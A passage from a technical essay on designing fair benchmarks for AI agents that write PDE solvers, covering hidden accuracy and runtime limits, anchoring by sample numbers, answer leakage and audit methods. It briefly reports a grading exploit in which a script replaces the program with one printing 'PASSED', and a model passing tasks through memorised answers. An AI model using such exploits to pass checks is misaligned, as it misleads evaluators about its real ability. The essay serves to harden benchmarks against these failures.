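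In the benchmark's elasticity example, the agent computes how a quarter-disc of elastic material deforms. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose quadratic elements, cells about 0.01 across and a direct solver. Its error was 1.68 × 10⁻⁷, about 35 times smaller than the permitted 5.93 × 10⁻⁶. But it failed because the run took 7.53 seconds and the hidden limit was 4.80.

A slightly coarser mesh would probably have passed. The estimates below assume that the error follows the cubic rule. The higher runtime figure assumes that solve time is proportional to the number of unknowns. The lower one assumes that it grows as that number to the power 1.5, which is typical of a good direct solver on a large two-dimensional problem.

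| Largest cell size | Error | Runtime | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 (measured) | 1.68 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.53 s | Fail on runtime |
| 0.013 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.4–4.5 s | Pass |
| 0.020 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.9–1.9 s | Pass |
| 0.030 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.3–0.8 s | Pass |
| 0.035 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.2–0.6 s | Fail on accuracy |

Some of the runtime, such as the time to load the library, doesn't depend on the mesh. Even if this fixed part took 3.8 seconds, cells of 0.02 would still pass, and the benchmark's baseline took only 1.60 seconds in total. The cubic rule should also hold despite the curved edge. Straight-sided cells normally lose some accuracy there, but here the boundary formula is also the exact solution, so it gives the right values wherever the mesh's edge lies.

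*PDEAgent-Bench* describes Gemini's solver in this case as accurate but "unnecessarily expensive". That would be a fair criticism if Gemini had known the target, but it couldn't tell how much of its accuracy was unnecessary. Other cases would have been a poor guide, since the convection–diffusion example permits an error 152 times larger and allows 6.5 times as long. An agent can't derive these limits from the physics, because they depend on the settings the benchmark's builders chose for each baseline.

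If the prompt had asked for a relative error below 10⁻⁵, the agent would still have had to choose the mesh, but it could have calculated a suitable one. In Dokken and colleagues' Poisson problem, quadratic elements with 16 cells per wavelength gave a relative error of about 0.0011. By the cubic rule, an error of 10⁻⁵ needs about 77 cells per wavelength. The source term and boundary data in the elasticity case have a wavelength of 2, so the cells should be about 0.026 across. If we scale from Gemini's measured result, that mesh would give an error of about 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ in about 1.1 seconds, which would pass on both error and runtime.

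### Requirements and methods

The error target, time budget and output grid are requirements, because the client would reject a simulation that didn't meet them. The mesh, time step and linear solver are methods. If an agent uses 40 cubic cells per side instead of 64 quadratic ones and gets an equally accurate answer just as quickly, the client has no reason to object.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent for the finite element software Abaqus that asks an engineer for missing information before it plans a model. In the paper's example, the engineer asks only for a cube under compression. The agent asks about the cube's size, material, load, supports and units, which output the engineer wants, and whether to include gravity. It doesn't ask what mesh to use, but it doesn't ask about accuracy or time either, so real requests may omit the last two more often than the case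 for disclosure assumes. The researchers wrote the checklist the agent works from, so its questions mostly reflect their view of what an engineer has to settle first.

Lei and colleagues then ran the agent 18 times on six problems, with a second language model playing the engineer. The second model checked the work 134 times and made 27 corrections. All 27 were about what the engineer wanted, such as the direction of a load or the shape in a drawing, not the software implementation. The agent proposed the modelling decisions itself. A human engineer might have objected to more of these decisions, but the result supports telling an agent what the client wants and letting it choose the method.

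### Should the prompt state the limits?

There are reasonable arguments for hiding even the requirements. A precise limit can help an agent reconstruct the baseline, although rounding the limit removes much of that risk. Clients are often vague, and judging how much accuracy a job needs is part of an engineer's expertise. Every agent faces the same hidden limits, so none has an obvious advantage.

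The argument from expertise would be stronger if the prompt included the purpose of the result. An engineer would aim for different accuracy in a first sketch and in a safety check, and could ask if the purpose was unclear. A single-shot agent isn't told the purpose and can't ask. Withholding the same information from every agent also doesn't affect them all equally. An agent that habitually uses fine meshes will fail more often for taking too long, and one that prefers coarse meshes will fail more often for being inaccurate. The score then partly measures how closely an agent's habits match those of the people who configured the baselines.

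A better defence is that the limits are wide. In the earlier example, where the baseline used 64 cells per side, any mesh with about 30 to 110 cells per side would pass. If solve time is proportional to the number of unknowns, a solver as efficient as that baseline can use about 14 times the minimum computation and still pass. Gemini's elasticity solver was less efficient than the baseline, so its range was only about sevenfold, and its mesh fell just outside that range.

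SimulCost states the accuracy level and asks for as little computation as possible.

| | PDEAgent-Bench, single-shot | SimulCost, single-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The agent knows that a limit exists | The agent knows the limit |
| Computation | The agent knows that a time limit exists | The agent knows that less is better |
| Result of too much accuracy | A fail if the run takes too long | A pass with a lower efficiency score |

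SimulCost would have given the elasticity solver a low efficiency score for wasted computation instead of failing its accurate answer. By the cubic rule, cells of 0.032 would have been accurate enough with about one tenth of the unknowns. If computation is proportional to the number of unknowns, the solver would have passed with an efficiency of about 0.1 relative to that coarser mesh.

Stating the target doesn't make the task easy. In Cao and colleagues' tests, the average success rate on a single guess fell from 64% at the low accuracy level to 39% at the high one. Successful guesses typically used two to six times as much computation as the reference. So the models still had plenty of room to show good or bad judgement after reading the requirement. That much extra computation would usually fit within PDEAgent-Bench's 14-fold range, although the two benchmarks use different problems.

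A time budget is harder to state usefully than an error target. "Under 5 seconds" means little to an agent that can't run its code and doesn't know the machine. PDEAgent-Bench measured runtimes on a server with 32 visible processor cores, and a prompt that states the time limit should also describe the hardware. SimulCost avoids this problem for most of its simulators by counting arithmetic operations, which an agent can estimate from the mesh and time step.

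On balance, a benchmark should state the requirements, rounded if necessary, and withhold the methods it wants to test. If it has to hide the limits, it should at least let the agent try again. In PDEAgent-Bench's three-attempt test, the elasticity agent would have learned from a runtime failure that its solver was accurate enough but too slow, and the obvious next step would have been a coarser mesh.

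### Leaving room in the scoring

An open choice is fair only if the scoring accepts any good answer to it. PDEAgent-Bench partly meets this condition because it compares values on a fixed output grid, regardless of how the solver computed them. The accuracy multiplier of 10 adds some tolerance for different meshes. Doubling the baseline's cell width makes the error about eight times larger with quadratic elements, which still passes, but about 16 times larger with cubic elements, which fails. The tolerance for coarser meshes therefore depends on the method.

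The ranking of the three best models stayed the same in the benchmark's sensitivity tests, which used accuracy multipliers of 2, 5, 10, 50 and 100 and runtime multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Verdicts on single cases are less stable, as the three failures among the worked examples show.

| Example | Multiplier it needed | Multiplier in use | Tested value at which it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection–diffusion | 11.0 on accuracy | 10 | 50 |
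| Helmholtz, square with a hole | 36 on accuracy | 10, with a floor of 10⁻⁶ | 50 |
| Elasticity | 4.7 on runtime | 3 | 5 |

The tests support the ranking of these three models, but they don't show whether hiding the limits was fair. The models wrote the rescored programs without knowing the limits. A model that knew them might have chosen a different mesh, and some models might have gained more than others. The tests also covered only DOLFINx, where the runtime multiplier made little difference. On deal.II, about 110 of Gemini's programs, over a third of its cases, were accurate but too slow. The runtime limit matters much more there, and *PDEAgent-Bench* doesn't report how the results would change with a different limit.

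Lei and colleagues used a simpler rule for their 18 runs. The answer to each problem was one number, such as a stress or a natural frequency, and a run passed if its answer was within 10% of the published reference. The references came from particular solvers, element types and meshes, so a sound model built with different choices could give an answer that differed from the reference by several percent.

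Sixteen of the 18 runs passed. Of the other two, one produced no result and one reported a stress with the wrong sign, an error of −198%. Any window between 8% and 197% would have given the same total, but with a window of 5%, only 12 runs would have passed.

Three of the four lost passes would have come from one problem, a tapered beam bending under its own weight, where the errors were +7.1%, +7.0% and +7.8%. Errors this similar suggest a consistent difference from the reference rather than random mistakes. The difference could be legitimate, since the reference came from a benchmark built on COMSOL and the agent used Abaqus, or the agent could have made the same modelling mistake three times. A pass within a wide window doesn't show which explanation is right. Refining the mesh would help, because if the offset stayed at 7%, mesh error could be ruled out.

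The right width for an accuracy limit depends on how well the evaluator knows the answer. PDEAgent-Bench's median limit is 0.23%, about 43 times tighter than Lei and colleagues' window, which is reasonable when the reference is an exact formula. But if the reference is off by 3%, a perfect solver will appear to be off by about 3% and fail a 1% limit. PDEAgent-Bench therefore checked its numerical references with an extra solution of intermediate fineness, and kept a case only if the second refinement changed the answer less than the first. The median change fell from 0.049% in the first refinement to 0.011% in the second, so most of these references are accurate enough for limits of a few tenths of a percent.

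### When a value has to be given

Some numerical choices seem to be part of the method but partly define the answer. One test is whether two competent engineers would get the same result if each refined their mesh until the result stopped changing. If so, the specification can leave the choice open. Otherwise, it has to supply the information that would make their results agree.

One of Lei and colleagues' problems, for example, asks for the first positive buckling eigenvalue of a bracket, which is the factor by which the applied load must grow before the structure buckles. If a bracket buckles at 120 newtons, an engineer who applies 1 newton gets 120 and one who applies 10 newtons gets 12. Both answers are right, so the task has to state the applied load or ask for the buckling load itself.

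The pressure in an enclosed flow is similarly ambiguous. When the velocity is fixed along the whole boundary, the Stokes equations determine the pressure only up to a constant. One solver may set the average pressure to zero and another may set the pressure to zero at a corner, so their pressure fields can differ by a large constant even though the flow is identical. A benchmark that scores pressure must state the convention or subtract each field's average before comparing them.

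Sometimes the task has to specify the mesh. At a sharp corner that points into an elastic part, the theoretical stress is infinite. The computed stress there keeps growing as the cells shrink, by roughly 37% per halving for a right-angled notch with free edges, so the answer depends on where the engineer stops refining. It would be better to ask for the stress at a fixed distance from the corner, but a task that asks for the corner value has to specify the mesh and element type. In many large-eddy simulations of turbulence, the cell size is part of the physical model because it also determines which eddies the model represents directly.

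Units, coordinate directions and sign conventions belong in the specification for the same reason. MarkovSim's instructions state conventions such as the coordinate system. The agent still used the wrong sign, which Lei and colleagues treat as the agent's error. Without a stated or standard convention, it would be hard to call the sign wrong.

A designer can also give a method because the task doesn't test it. For example, SimulCost fixes the Courant number at 0.25 in a task that tests something else. This is fair because every agent gets the same value and the score isn't meant to measure that choice.

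### Hidden tests that require unstated details

An agent can solve a software task and still fail if the evaluator withholds a detail the agent can't infer. This happens even in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that engineers had screened for fairness. One task asks the agent to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", but the task description never mentions that name. An agent that fixes the problem but names its function differently fails as soon as the tests load.

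OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports this case from an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, including tests that enforced particular implementation details (35.5%) and tests of features that the description didn't mention (18.8%). The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model had trouble with, but the faulty tasks still make up at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

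The hidden details also gave an advantage to models that had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from a later release of the software. Withholding a necessary detail can therefore increase the effect of leakage, because only a model that remembers the detail can pass reliably.

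OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In one task, the description shows a line with one leading space, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the description exactly will fail.

*What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) measured how much such gaps matter. In SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of longer software projects, 25 of the 98 graded milestones had a test that depended on a name or file path that the agent could neither read nor infer. Groups of code with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar groups without one. The groups could differ in other ways, so Ding also removed single hidden names from the reference solution. The tests then failed to compile in 126 of 128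 cases, which leaves little doubt that the hidden names caused the higher failure rate.

The ranking of agents held when Ding removed the affected tests, much as PDEAgent-Bench's ranking held under different multipliers. But scores within projects changed, and the affected tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names. A stable ranking helps someone choose between agents, but it doesn't show what share of tasks an agent can do.

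A hidden error limit is a milder problem than a hidden function name. An agent has almost no chance of guessing "get_annotation", while the elasticity agent could have passed with any cell size from about 0.013 to 0.032. But in both cases, sound work can fail because of a fact that only the evaluator knew.

Sometimes it is better to make the tests more flexible than to add every missing detail to the description. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* presents a SWE-Bench Pro task of 6,008 characters, with about 39 code symbols, as an example of over-specification. Its own feature tasks use short, natural requests, and an AI agent follows expert-designed recipes to write tests that fit each submitted solution. Such tests could accept a correct function under any name, though the score then depends on how well that agent writes them. A PDE benchmark is easier to score, because its tests can compare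 numbers on a grid without inspecting the code.

Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail, including the hidden requirements its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. PDEAgent-Bench already publishes its limits and separates crashes, inaccurate answers and slow answers, so a reader can classify a solver like Gemini's elasticity program as accurate but slow, even though it counts as a failure in the headline pass rate.

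## How can a designer test a specification for anchoring and leakage?

A designer can find most leaks by inspecting the finished prompt and submitting a few trivial programs. Anchoring is harder to detect because it only shows up in what agents do. Researchers have separately used several parts of the anchoring experiment below, but nobody seems to have run the whole experiment on simulation tasks.

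### Five versions of one prompt

The experiment gives an agent the same cases with five versions of the text about one numerical decision. For mesh resolution, they could be:

| Version | Text about the mesh |
|---|---|
| Silence | None |
| Role-only | "Choose a mesh resolution. It affects accuracy and runtime." |
| Low value | The role-only text and a sample output containing "mesh_resolution: 32" |
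| High value | The same, with 256 |
| Calibration value | The same, with the number of cells in the case's hidden baseline |

Comparing silence with the role-only text shows whether naming the decision helps. The low and high values measure anchoring, and the calibration value shows how much a leaked setting would help. Huang and colleagues used pairs of low and high anchors, as did Jhang. The other two comparisons are proposals based on questions that earlier experiments left open.

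The number should appear as a placeholder, because an agent that uses 32 cells when told to is just following instructions. The low and high values should also be the same in every case. If they were instead half and double each baseline's resolution, they would carry information about the case, and an agent would be right to move toward them.

Everything else has to stay fixed, including the model, its reasoning effort, the library guide, the hardware and the pass limits. The prompts should also be identical apart from the text under test.

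The designer should record the settings the agent chooses as well as whether it passes. An agent that goes from 50 to 100 cells per side may pass both times, so the verdicts alone would not show the change. *PDEAgent-Bench* has an optional diagnostic field for mesh resolution, but a program that crashes may never write it. Reading the setting from the source code, which the benchmark saves for every submission, is safer. The designer should also record the element degree, because an agent that switches from quadratic to linear elements has a good reason to use more cells.

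### Measuring the shift in mesh size

Suppose the agent's median choice is 64 cells per side after seeing 32, and 128 after seeing 256. The ordinary anchoring index divides the change in the median by the gap between the anchors:

linear index = (128 − 64) / (256 − 32) = 0.29

The logarithmic index compares ratios:

log index = ln(128/64) / ln(256/32) = ln 2 / ln 8 = 0.33

The linear and logarithmic indices are close here, but they can differ a lot. If the medians were 16 and 32, the linear index would drop to 0.07 and the logarithmic one would still be 0.33. The logarithmic result makes more sense for resolution, because doubling the number of cells divides the error by about the same factor at any starting resolution. With quadratic elements, that factor is about eight both from 16 to 32 cells and from 64 to 128.

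The linear index also depends on whether a program sets its mesh by the number of cells per side or by the cell size. For medians of 40 and 80 cells, the linear index is 0.18 when calculated from the number of cells and 0.46 when calculated from their size. The logarithmic index is 0.33 in both cases.

The role-only version shows which anchor had more effect. If the agent chooses 100 cells when it sees no number, then on a logarithmic scale the low anchor moved its choice 39% of the way from 100 to 32, and the high anchor moved it 26% of the way from 100 to 256.

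Suitable meshes differ between cases, so the designer should calculate an index for each case and take the median. Two of Huang and colleagues' choices would be risky here. They took the absolute value of each index, so a model that moved away from the anchors could count as anchored. They also dropped the highest and lowest 15% of answers, which would make an agent that copies the placeholder in one run out of ten look unaffected.

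### Judging a change in the pass rate

The designer also needs to know whether the shift changes the score. Since every version uses the same cases, McNemar's paired test is suitable. It ignores the cases that get the same verdict under both versions. If the change in text has no effect, the remaining cases should split about evenly. If b cases pass only under one version and c pass only under the other, then

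z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Chance alone produces a z beyond ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

On the 645 cases of PDEAgent-Bench, a change of 3 percentage points is about 19 cases. If 10% of the verdicts differ, b + c is about 65, which could be 42 cases in one direction and 23 in the other. Then z = 19/√65 ≈ 2.4, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time. The same change is less convincing when more verdicts differ, and at 20% z falls to about 1.7. If the pass rates were near 50% and were treated as coming from two separate sets of cases, z would be only about 1.1.

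*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a repaired edition of the coding benchmark, reports paired counts of this kind. The model GLM-5.3 solved 15 of the 642 tasks only with one agent framework and 21 only with another. These counts give a z of magnitude 1.0, and the paper reports a p-value of 0.41, so the 0.9-point gap is no evidence that either framework is better.

Five versions allow ten comparisons, and one could easily look significant by chance, so the designer should choose the important comparisons in advance. With three planned comparisons, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 5% to about 1.7%, which would make the 3-point example borderline.

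An unchanged pass rate doesn't rule out anchoring. A high value could help cases with strict accuracy limits pass and make others fail by running too slowly, leaving the total the same. The balance between these effects depends on the time limit. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of about 20 points between two agent frameworks running GPT 5.4 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Most of the gap disappeared when the agents had more time. The time limit in that study applied to the agent's working time, but a limit on solver runtime could distort a comparison in the same way. Rescoring the saved programs with a looser runtime limit would show how much the result depends on it.

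### Why one run isn't enough

An agent can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, so some verdicts will change even if the text has no effect. PDEAgent-Bench generated one solver per case, at temperature 0 where the provider allowed it. At that setting, a model always picks the most probable next word fragment. According to the paper, reruns may still differ a little because providers can update a hosted model or how it generates text.

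Temperature 0 can also hide a real effect. If a stray number raises the probability of a coarse mesh from 10% to 40%, the most probable answer may stay the same. Huang and colleagues used each model's default sampling settings so they could compare whole distributions of answers.

With little extra work, a designer can check for noise by running the role-only version twice. If 8% of verdicts differ between those two runs, then most of a 10% difference between two versions is probably noise. Running every version several times is a better test. Repeated runs of one case aren't independent cases, so the designer should first average each version's runs on each case, then compare the versions case by case.

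Dan and colleagues ran three models in three frameworks on all 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the framework 0.3%. They attribute the remaining 65% to variation between runs, but each combination attempted each task only once, so the 65% also includes any tendency of particular agents to do well on particular tasks. Still, a change of wording could easily have as small an effect as the framework did, and a single run would probably miss it.

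The experiment is inexpensive. The GPT-5.4 calls in PDEAgent-Bench's main test cost $58.85 for 1,468 solvers, or about 4 cents each. At that price, five versions of 645 cases, with five runs of each, would need 16,125 calls and cost about $650. Running the generated programs would take additional computing time.

### Checking for leaks

The simplest check is to search the finished prompt, including the library guide and any sample output, for every value in the evaluator's part of the case record. These values include file paths and formulas as well as numbers, and the search should cover equivalent forms. For example, a 64 by 64 mesh of linear elements could also appear as a cell size of 0.015625 or as 4,225 unknowns.

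This search will produce many false alarms, since an element degree of 2 matches every squared term in the prompt, so a person has to judge the matches. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check problems flagged by automated audits, the engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks. They rejected leakage claims most often, with 26 of those rejections.

A cleaner proposed test is to change a hidden setting, for example from 64 to 61, and rebuild the prompt. PDEAgent-Bench builds its prompts deterministically, so any difference in the prompt means that the hidden setting reaches the agent in some form. The test doesn't work for the exact solution, because the source term is supposed to change with it. It also misses values typed into a library guide by hand, so the search is still necessary.

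Formulas need a different check, which a computer algebra program can run. The program substitutes each formula the agent can see, such as a boundary value, an initial condition or a source term, into the equation and tests whether the result equals the source term. It should also try constant multiples of each formula. This check would have caught the boundary formula that revealed the solution in the convection–diffusion example. It is also a proposal, but it needs only the case files and no language model.

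The designer can then submit programs that don't solve anything, such as one that returns zeros everywhere, one that copies the boundary formula across the grid, and one that returns a multiple of the source term. All of them should fail, and the calibration solver should pass, which confirms that the scoring accepts a good answer.

Published work supports this kind of test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, ran an agent that did nothing on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. It passed 38% of them, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. It could pass because those tasks count refusing an impossible request as success. Dan and colleagues confirmed that an empty submission fails all 642 of their tasks and that the reference solution passes them all.

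They also found a less obvious trivial program. When the evaluator graded work inside the agent's own workspace, a script could replace the Python program with one that printed "PASSED" and get full marks. They now copy the agent's changes into a fresh workspace before grading.

The designer could also test how much the benchmark depends on the choice of mesh by writing a correct solver for each equation family and running it with the same settings in every case, such as quadratic elements with 64 cells per side. If these solvers passed 90% of the cases, a good score would be weak evidence of an agent's judgement, though a stray number in the specification could still lower scores by pushing agents away from 64.

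### One specification written three ways

Dan and colleagues apply a rule similar to PDEAgent-Bench's to ordinary software. If a hidden test checks a behaviour, the instruction must state the behaviour without describing how the reference solution implements it. One instruction leaked the solution by specifying which block of error-handling code to update. The repaired version specifies only which errors the application should raise when decryption fails.

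The following invented PDE task shows the same kind of repair. The hidden solution is x(1−x)·sin(πy), and the baseline uses quadratic elements with 48 cells per side. The first draft leaks:

> Solve −Δu = (2 + π²x(1−x))·sin(πy) on the unit square, with u = x(1−x)·sin(πy) on the boundary. Return u at 50 by 50 evenly spaced points within 10 seconds on the 32-core test server. The relative error must be below 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the error of the run in poisson_P2_N48.

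The boundary formula is the answer. The file name gives the baseline's element degree and resolution, and the last sentence gives its error. A second draft removes all of this but adds a sample output:

> Solve −Δu = (2 + π²x(1−x))·sin(πy) on the unit square, with u = 0 on the boundary. Return u at 50 by 50 evenly spaced points within 10 seconds on the 32-core test server. The relative error must be below 10⁻⁴. Save your settings in this format: mesh_resolution: 128, element_degree: 1.

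Replacing the boundary formula with 0 doesn't change the problem, because the formula is zero on all four sides. An agent can infer much less about the baseline from the rounded error limit. But the sample values are arbitrary and could anchor an agent. Based on scaling Dokken and colleagues' Poisson results, linear elements on a 128 by 128 mesh would give a relative error of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, so an agent that kept both values would fail. An agent that kept only the mesh size and used quadratic elements would be several hundred times more accurate than necessary.

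The third draft describes the decisions without giving values:

> Solve −Δu = (2 + π²x(1−x))·sin(πy) on the unit square, with u = 0 on the boundary. Return u at 50 by 50 evenly spaced points within 10 seconds on the 32-core test server. The relative error must be below 10⁻⁴. Choose the mesh resolution and element degree, which affect accuracy and runtime, and decide how to solve the linear system. The mesh need not match the output points. Save your settings as the integers mesh_resolution and element_degree.

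The 50 has to stay because it defines the output. The sentence about the output points makes clear that 50 isn't a suggested mesh size, but the number may still have some influence on the agent.

The symbolic check tests only formulas that appear in the prompt, so it would still miss a solution that an agent can derive from them. The factor sin(πy) in the source suggests a solution of the form X(x)·sin(πy), and an agent that tries this form can find X = x(1−x) by hand.

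Removing text from a specification can also remove information the agent needs. To guard against this, Dan and colleagues gave each repaired instruction to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, and accepted the repair only if the engineer's program passed the hidden tests. A PDE benchmark could do the same with someone who knows the finite element method.

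### What published checklists ask

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist is the best known of these guides. It partly reflects evaluation bodies' practice, since four of its authors were at the UK AI Safety Institute and it draws on evaluation frameworks from that institute and from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. Designers who follow the checklist state tool versions and answer formats in the task text. They also isolate agents from the correct answers, make guessing difficult, provide an automatic solver that proves each task is possible, and report statistical significance and baselines.

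The isolation rule covers the boundary-data leak in principle, but a reviewer could tick that item without noticing that the boundary formula is the answer. A PDE benchmark therefore also needs the symbolic check. The checklist has no item for whether a number or example in the prompt might steer the agent's choices.

The 2026 guides focus on mismatches between the task text and the tests. Buchanan and colleagues found that 28 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks needed repair. More than half of those had such a mismatch, such as a test that required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical when the instructions didn't say so. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that checks for underspecified requirements, contradictions and impossible tasks, and doesn't require running an agent.

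These audits mostly lead designers to add information. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks mainly because of an unstated requirement, and 18 mainly because of a leak. An auditor who treated a missing mesh size as an unstated requirement might recommend one as a repair. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule that helps avoid this. The agent is at fault if it fails to use a standard technique that the prompt can reasonably leave unstated, but the task is at fault if the agent has to guess what the test requires. Under this rule, a specification can leave out the mesh size.

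| Guide | Unstated requirements | Leaked answers | Numbers that may anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Tool versions and answer formats | Yes | No |
| Dan and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buchanan and colleagues | Yes | No separate category | No |

Automated auditors also make too many mistakes to work alone. Buchanan and colleagues compared their system's flags with the repairs that human maintainers released. Of the flagged tasks, 57% were among those repaired, and the system missed 29% of the repairs, even though its findings had influenced the choice of repairs. It did better on a sample of 34 tasks from other benchmarks, where people confirmed 12 of its 14 flags, but it still missed a wrong reference answer.

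The guides probably overlook anchoring because they grew out of software and web tasks, where a number in the prompt is usually a requirement. A mesh size is different because many values can be right, and choosing one is part of the test. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) applies Zhu and colleagues' checklist to scientific machine learning tasks that involve a similar kind of choice. It reports the variation between runs and compares agents with a baseline that only tunes numerical settings. Both are useful for a PDE benchmark too, but neither tests whether the prompt influenced the settings an agent chose.
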